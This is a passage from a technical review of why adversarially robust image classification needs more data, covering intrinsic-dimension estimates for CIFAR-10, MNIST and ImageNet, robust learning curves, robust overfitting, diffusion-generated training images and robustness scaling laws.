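Even the highest value, 43, is tiny compared with the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet picture at the usual size.

To test the method, Pope and colleagues generated pictures of dogs with a network whose input has a chosen number of free values, which is an upper limit on the pictures' dimension. With 10 free values, the estimates were around 10. But with 10,000 pictures and m = 20, they were 28 for 32 free values, 32 for 64 and 31 for 128, so the method seems unable to measure dimensions much above 30 at this sample size.

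A second test gives more reason to doubt the estimates. Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 in 256 directions, which raises the true dimension to at least 256, but with m = 5 the estimate rose only from 21 to 28. With noise in 2,560 directions, it was 197. They expected some underestimation because the variation between photographs can mask the noise and because there are too few images.

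Other neighbour-based methods give different estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension. Pope and colleagues obtained 7 from distances along a graph of neighbours, 11 from the two-neighbour method and 96 from a version of maximum likelihood that corrects for curvature and uneven density. The two-neighbour method also gave a higher dimension for MNIST than for CIFAR-100.

### Estimates from diffusion models

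*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) argues that the neighbour-based values are far too low. On two kinds of artificial image with a true dimension of 100, maximum likelihood gave estimates between 34 and 40, while the paper's own method gave 98 and 100.

Their method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Near the surface on which the data lie, the quickest way to remove a little noise is to move back to the surface along a perpendicular. So they add slight noise to an image thousands of times, record the direction in which the model would move each copy, and count the independent directions. This count is the number of directions perpendicular to the surface, and subtracting it from d gives k.

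On MNIST, the diffusion method estimated an intrinsic dimension of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, with the other digits in between. Each figure is the highest estimate from several images of that digit. Maximum likelihood gave 13 to 14 for the dataset. As a check, Stanczuk and colleagues trained networks to compress images of each digit to varying numbers of values and then reconstruct them. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 13 values and levelled off near the diffusion estimate.

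Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found a faster way to estimate the dimension k from a diffusion model. Noise of size σ spreads the data out in the d − k directions perpendicular to the surface, so the probability density at an image is proportional to σ^(k − d), and the slope of the log density against log σ is k − d. They found an average k of about 130 for MNIST, where d = 784 and the slope is therefore about −654, and about 170 for Fashion-MNIST. Their proof covered only flat surfaces, but Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, proved that the method is also correct under more realistic assumptions.

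The method doesn't yet give a dependable value for colour photographs. Kamkari and colleagues needed a different network architecture to generate good CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, and their automatic choice of noise level failed with that architecture. The estimates still ranked images sensibly. On CIFAR-10, their rank correlation with compressed file size was 0.82.

The estimates may disagree partly because they measure dimension at different scales. Kamkari and colleagues show that the surface of a thin doughnut has dimension 2 at a low noise level and dimension 1 at a high one, because at a large scale it looks like a circle. Nearest-neighbour estimates on a sparse dataset measure dimension at a large scale, because the neighbours are far apart. The MNIST models of Stanczuk and colleagues used noise down to a size of about 0.01 and could detect very faint variation. A sup-norm attack with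 ε = 0.1 can move a digit by about 2.2 along a typical direction, so a robust classifier can't use most of that faint variation. The dimension at about the scale of the attack would be more useful for robustness, but none of these studies was designed to estimate it.

The bias also makes it risky to compare estimates. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the error of the two-neighbour and maximum-likelihood methods grows drastically with the true dimension. It also proves that the layers of an ordinary neural network can't raise the dimension of the data. Yet the estimates typically rise in the early layers, even for images of a single ImageNet class, so a higher estimate doesn't always mean a higher dimension.

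### Photographs compared with what networks accept

Salvatore and colleagues used two measures of dimension, the two-neighbour method and the participation ratio. To compute the participation ratio, we find the principal components of the data, with variances λ₁ to λ_d, and take

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The participation ratio is 10 if the data have equal variance in 10 directions and none in the others. It is only 4 if the variance is 10 in one direction and 0.01 in each of 1,000 others. The ratio can also be much higher than the intrinsic dimension. The curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t), which Stanczuk and colleagues use as a test case, has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 100.

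The table compares CIFAR-10 photographs of one class with the images that networks assign to one class with more than 90% confidence. The two-neighbour values for the networks are lower bounds.

| Set of images | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | 24 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | 250 | at least 150 |

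The most robust networks therefore still accept a set of images whose participation ratio is about 25 times that of the photographs. When the ratio for a class was especially low, some of the accepted images became recognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, these classes were horses (ratio 140), dogs (133) and deer (80). Almost all other accepted images looked like noise.

At ImageNet resolution the contrast is greater. Photographs of one class have a participation ratio of about 20, compared with more than 130,000 for the images that an ordinary network assigns to that class. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, the set of images matched to a string of random letters was as large as the set matched to a description of a bedroom.

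Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the high dimension of these sets. But the correlation between dimension and robustness could partly come from starting with random noise, whose variation survives only small changes. For the sets with the lowest dimension, the squared distance from start to finish is about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random images. A change that large can erase the variation in the starting noise, which lowers the measured dimension.

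Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly, so most real photographs fall below the confidence threshold for the sets in the last row of the table.

The value of 24 for photographs is uncertain. Salvatore and colleagues think there were enough photographs for a reliable estimate, but Pope and colleagues got 11 for CIFAR-10 as a whole with the same method, and the diffusion results for MNIST suggest that both values could be too low.

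### Is a dimension of 24 low?

For nearest neighbours, 24 is not low at all. In the box-counting bound, halving the scale multiplies the number of examples by 2^k.

| k | Where the value comes from | Factor for halving the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | MNIST, maximum likelihood | 8,192 |
| 24 | CIFAR-10 classes, two neighbours | 17 million |
| 43 | ImageNet, maximum likelihood | 9 trillion |
| 130 | MNIST, diffusion model | 10^39 |

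CIFAR-10's training images are too sparse for the measured separation to guarantee robust nearest-neighbour classification. With r = 0.106 and ε = 0.031, the method is guaranteed to be right if a training image of the correct class lies within 2(r − ε) = 0.15 of the test image. The random-label experiment gives an estimate of the actual distance to the nearest training image. After relabelling, about nine in ten training images have a different label from any given test image, so the nearest of these is practically the nearest overall. Its average distance was 0.475, about 3.2 times the distance required. If k is 24 at these scales, closing this gap would take about a trillion times as many training images, or 5 × 10^16 instead of 50,000.

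The same kind of calculation is far too pessimistic about ordinary learning. With k = 24 in place of d, the simplified formula for smooth label probabilities gives a requirement of about 8 × 10^16 examples to get within 5 percentage points of the best possible error, but ordinary networks classify 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training on 50,000. Photographs must have helpful structure beyond a low dimension, and the coverage bound doesn't show whether that structure also helps under attack. In MNIST it does, because the pixels are nearly binary, and robust learning works well even though diffusion estimates put the dimension above 100.

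Dimension seems to affect ordinary sample complexity. Pope and colleagues trained networks to distinguish generated pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles. At a fixed image size, the networks needed more training examples when the pictures were generated from more free values. On real datasets, the number of examples needed mostly rose with the estimated dimension, with some exceptions when there were few examples. They didn't attack the networks, so the experiments don't show how dimension affects the robust sample-complexity gap.

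A low k isn't sufficient in theory either. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) estimate that covering a surface takes roughly its volume divided by δ^k examples. The volume can be enormous even when k is 1, because a curve can wind through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube. They prove that learning a simple neural network's outputs on such curves is computationally hard. When the volume is moderate and k is fixed, interpolating between examples is enough to learn them. They suspect that real images fall between these two cases, with a dimension that varies from place to place.

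Li and colleagues' lower bound on network size does not apply at the measured values. At k = 24, it applies only to classes closer than about 0.09, and the distance measured on CIFAR-10 is 0.212. Ignoring constants, k would have to be about 138 for the bound to apply at that distance.

### Sparse images and sparse labels

A photograph can be sparse in the sense that adding together a few well-chosen patterns reproduces most of it. Labels can be sparse in the sense that they depend on only a few pixels. The results for sparse linear classifiers are about sparsity in labels, but most of the evidence is about sparsity in images.

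Salvatore and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 photographs with a long-established rule that, in natural images, power falls like 1/f² with spatial frequency f, where higher frequencies correspond to finer detail. If the rule held exactly for a 32-by-32 grey image, the lowest 5% of frequencies would carry a little over half of the variation around the average brightness, and the lowest fifth about three quarters. The variation in photographs is therefore concentrated in coarse patterns, but the rest is spread over many fine ones, with no sharp cut-off.

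This concentration matters under a sup-norm attack. Such an attack can move an image by about the same amount along a wave pattern of any frequency f, because the pattern's absolute values have nearly the same sum at every frequency. But the natural variation along the pattern shrinks like 1/f, so relative to that variation, the attack is 16 times as large at f = 16 as at f = 1. High-frequency patterns can therefore act like the faint coordinate in Prach and Lampert's example, provided they help identify the label.

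However, a classifier that uses only coarse patterns isn't necessarily sparse in the pixels. For example, a classifier that uses only average brightness relies on a single pattern but puts weight on every pixel, so it doesn't get the saving that sparse linear classifiers do.

Pope and colleagues resized generated pictures of two dog breeds to between 16 and 256 pixels on a side by copying or dropping pixels. The number of training examples needed for a given accuracy hardly changed. The originals were 128 pixels wide, so the smallest version keeps one pixel in 64, at the same positions in every picture. A classifier therefore doesn't need most of the pixels to predict the label, at least for these generated pictures and without an attack.

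But 256 pixels with three colour values each still make 768 coordinates, far more than the handful in the sparse models. Dropping nearly identical pixels also doesn't weaken a sup-norm attack much, just as copying pixels doesn't strengthen it.

Labels of photographs probably don't depend on a few fixed pixels, because objects can appear anywhere in the frame. Yang and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 training images by up to four pixels and mirrored some of them without changing the labels, and ordinary networks still reached 94% accuracy. A classifier that relied on a few fixed pixels would have received different parts of the object each time.

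The sparse theory depends on how small the sum of absolute pixel weights can be in a classifier that is accurate under attack, or on how few fixed pixels such a classifier can use. None of these studies measures either quantity, or counts how many wave patterns it takes to reproduce a photograph to within the attack radius.

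## What training on image subsets and principal components shows

One can train networks on increasingly large subsets of one dataset and compare how quickly standard and robust accuracy rise. This is a more direct test than measuring separation or intrinsic dimension. It can give a rough estimate of the robust sample-complexity gap on that dataset, but it can't show whether the gap grows with the ambient dimension d, since an image dataset has only one d.

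### Learning curves for robust accuracy

Schmidt and colleagues ran this test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They trained networks on nested subsets of each dataset against sup-norm attacks of several radii, then attacked each network at several radii. For every training-set size and test radius, they kept the best accuracy any network reached, to learn about the dataset rather than a particular network.

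On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more training images than reaching the same standard accuracy. The comparison is clearest on SVHN because it has more than 600,000 training images. Standard accuracy levelled off there with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. The paper shows these results only as curves and doesn't quantify the gap.

The levelling off is weak evidence by itself, because standard accuracy close to 100% has to level off, while low robust accuracy can still rise. Comparing the two at equal accuracy avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the learner. On MNIST, for example, the fixed thresholding layer reduced the number of images needed for robustness without changing the data.

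Prach and Lampert measured certified robust accuracy, which doesn't depend on how good an attack is. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose class scores never move a greater Euclidean distance than the input does. If the correct class leads every other class by more than √2·ε, no input change of Euclidean length ε can change the prediction. Their radius was 36/255, or about 0.14, so the lead must exceed about 0.2. An attack of this size is small. It can change one colour value by 36 of the 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two-thirds of a level each.

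When Prach and Lampert trained on fewer images, they made proportionally more passes over the data, so all runs used the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy started near chance level and barely rose at first, while on MNIST it leveled off near the top. They interpreted all three results as parts of the same S-shaped curve. Extra passes over a fixed training set also helped, but much less, and the gains shrank as training went on.

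With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy was 62%, while an ordinary network reached a standard accuracy of 94%. At five points per doubling, closing the 32-point gap would take roughly 6.4 doublings, or about 4.2 million images, 84 times as many. These networks would probably need more, since the curve flattens at high accuracy. The best 1-Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert cite used a million additional generated images and reached 78.1%, while five points per doubling would predict about 84%. However, a better learner might need fewer images, and a network can withstand attacks on some images that it fails to certify.

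Convolutional networks apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, which greatly helps ordinary learning. But after long training, their certified accuracy was about the same as that of fully connected networks, which lack this built-in structure. At least for 1-Lipschitz networks, then, some of the structure that makes photographs easy to learn from seems to be of little use against adversarial attacks.

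Prach and Lampert suggest that certified accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of training images because the nearest training image gets closer at about that rate. From distances within CIFAR-10, they estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 28, which means that doubling the number of images brings the nearest neighbour only 2.4% closer. They also found that 1-Lipschitz networks are more often right on test images that have a training image close to them, measured by angle. But their suggestion is an intuition about the shape of the curve, and it doesn't explain why each doubling adds five points.

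### Strong and faint directions in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert's hypercube example has a faint coordinate that an attack can erase, and they looked for a counterpart in CIFAR-10. They ranked the 3,072 principal components of the images from most to least variance. For each experiment, they kept only some components of every training and test image and turned the result back into an image. They then trained an ordinary convolutional network for standard accuracy and a 1-Lipschitz one for certified accuracy.

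The principal components after the first 512 contain about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone classified about 85% of test images correctly. Training on just the last 1,024 components, which contain 0.02% of the variance, gave 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The table shows test accuracy for other selections.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
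|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The second row most resembles the hypercube example. The first 16 components act like the signs. A 1-Lipschitz network can fit them on the training images, reaching 97% certified accuracy when trained without random crops and flips, but it generalizes poorly to new images. The faint components, which act like the last coordinate, raise standard accuracy from 43% to 86% but certified accuracy by only four percentage points.

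There are three reasons to be careful with this comparison.

Most of the faint components are too large for the attack to erase completely. CIFAR-10's colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so 2% of the variance corresponds to a typical Euclidean length of about 2 per image, which is 14 times the attack radius of 0.14. The attack can cancel only the much smaller part that a network uses to tell the classes apart. For the last 1,024 components, the typical length is about 0.2, and two images are usually about 0.28 apart. Moving each image by 0.14 is just enough to make them identical, so robust classification on these components fails even for the training images.

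It is also unclear why the first 16 components generalize badly. In the hypercube example, the signs determine the label completely, and a learner with enough examples would find the rule. Sixteen numbers per photograph capture little more than its broad layout of light and colour, which may not be enough to identify the object, however many training examples there are. Training on these components with increasing numbers of images could help show whether the problem is too few examples or too little information, but Prach and Lampert report these tests only for a fixed training set.

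The third row is the most serious problem. Deleting the faint coordinate from the hypercube example makes ordinary learning as hard as robust learning. But when we delete the 2,560 faintest components from CIFAR-10, ordinary learning still reaches 91%, and the 30-point difference from certified accuracy remains. So those components can't be the main reason for the difference. Fainter directions among the first 512 might play the same role as the hypercube's faint coordinate, since variance falls steadily across components. But components 17 to 512 also provide most of what a robust network can use, since adding them to the selection in the second row raises certified accuracy from 35% to 62%.

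The experiments therefore show that CIFAR-10 contains faint directions that help ordinary networks far more than robust ones. They don't show that learning the rest of the signal takes exponentially many images, or even that more images would be enough to learn it.

### Training methods and model size

Yang and colleagues, who measured the separation of these datasets, blamed poor robust accuracy on training methods. Others have suspected that the networks are too small or have the wrong architecture. Prach and Lampert tested both of these ideas. A fully connected 1-Lipschitz network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images even at radius 1, seven times the usual radius, so it had enough capacity to fit all 50,000 images. They also trained a single architecture with different settings of the loss function. One setting gave 93.2% standard accuracy and zero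 certified accuracy, while another gave 76.8% standard accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. The architecture can generalize well, but no setting they tried did well on both measures.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that adversarial training can also last too long. In ordinary deep learning, test error usually keeps falling or levels off when training continues after the network fits its training set. In adversarial training, robust test error reached a minimum and then rose while the loss on attacked training images kept falling, which they call robust overfitting. The table shows robust test error under sup-norm attacks, with ε = 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

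| Dataset | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Early stopping improved robustness as much as most of the newer training methods of the time did. Plain adversarial training with early stopping had a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with a reported 43.4% for TRADES, then a leading method. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Larger and smaller networks overfitted too. Penalties on the weights and stronger image augmentation did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images was the one partial exception, as it gave better networks at some points in training but unstable results.

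A shortage of data would produce this pattern, because a network that has run out of general rules to learn can only lower its training loss by memorising. But the choice of when to stop training alone changed robust error on CIFAR-10 by eight points, so a learning curve from a poorly stopped run would make robustness seem to need more images than it does. Overfitting also doesn't explain the 43.2% robust error that remains when training stops at the best time.

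### Are generated images extra samples?

Most progress since then has come with larger training sets. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture from the same 2020 paper. The one trained on the standard 50,000 images has a robust accuracy of 57.1% and a standard accuracy of 85.3%. With additional data, these rise to 65.9% and 91.1%.

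More recent networks mostly train on images from a diffusion model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares the improvement from these images with the improvement from changing the training method. The changed method adds a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of the diffusion model. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a sup-norm radius of 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

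| Generated images | Network | Adversarial training | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 71.3% | 72.0% |

The added term contributes between 0.5 and 2.5 points, while the first million images contribute about eight. The next 19 million images add about four points, or less than one point per doubling. Part of that gain comes from longer training. At one million images, doubling the training time alone added 0.6 points.

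Salvatore and colleagues count the use of generated images as a sign that robustness needs more samples. But these images are not new samples under the definition of sample complexity, because the diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10. The whole procedure, including the generator, is a learner that uses the original training set. In this sense, the rise from 55% to 71% comes from a better training method and supports Yang and colleagues' explanation. It also means the older learning curves overstate how many real images robustness requires. The 2020 comparison is better evidence for a shortage of data, because that network's additional data did not come from CIFAR-10.

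With more training images, robust networks also lose less standard accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the standard accuracy of adversarially trained networks rises from 84.6% without generated images to 94.4% with 50 million, although the networks also differ. This is some evidence against the idea that standard and robust accuracy must conflict on photographs.

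### Scaling laws and the current record

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the test loss, which combines losses with and without an attack. For images of perfect quality, one of these formulas is

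loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. The formula also predicted the results for two image generators that they had left out of the fit.

With good images, additional computing power is best used to increase network size (N) and the amount of training data (D) at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained with the same computing power on more images, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. The largest network reached 73.71% after training on 300 million different generated images.

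This was still the highest reliable figure on RobustBench in 2026. Bunzel reports a record of 75.28% for a modified version of the same network, but a stronger attack lowers that figure to 73.10%. The best network on the list trained without added or generated images reaches 58.09%. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class, the RobustBench record is 42.66%.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching the human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, almost a billion times as many as their best network used. If the number of weights and the number of images grow at the same rate, this implies on the order of ten trillion training images. That is far more than the 4.2 million estimated above from Prach and Lampert's results, but the sup-norm attacks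 of 8/255 used here can be 12 times as long in Euclidean distance as the attacks in that estimate. The larger figure is also extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude and assumes training runs designed to save computing power rather than images, so a learner that passed over each image many times would need fewer.

The human accuracy figure comes from the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack defeated their best network. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions and then the originals, and were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked versions. If they had classified all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some clearly showed a different object; for example, a horse had come to look like another animal.

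As with the altered MNIST digits, the original label no longer fits these images, so more training data is the wrong remedy. A classifier could in principle still exceed 90%, because the measured classes are more than 2ε apart and it could keep the original label on every image, even where people see something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, so changed labels explain only part of the network's 26% error rate.
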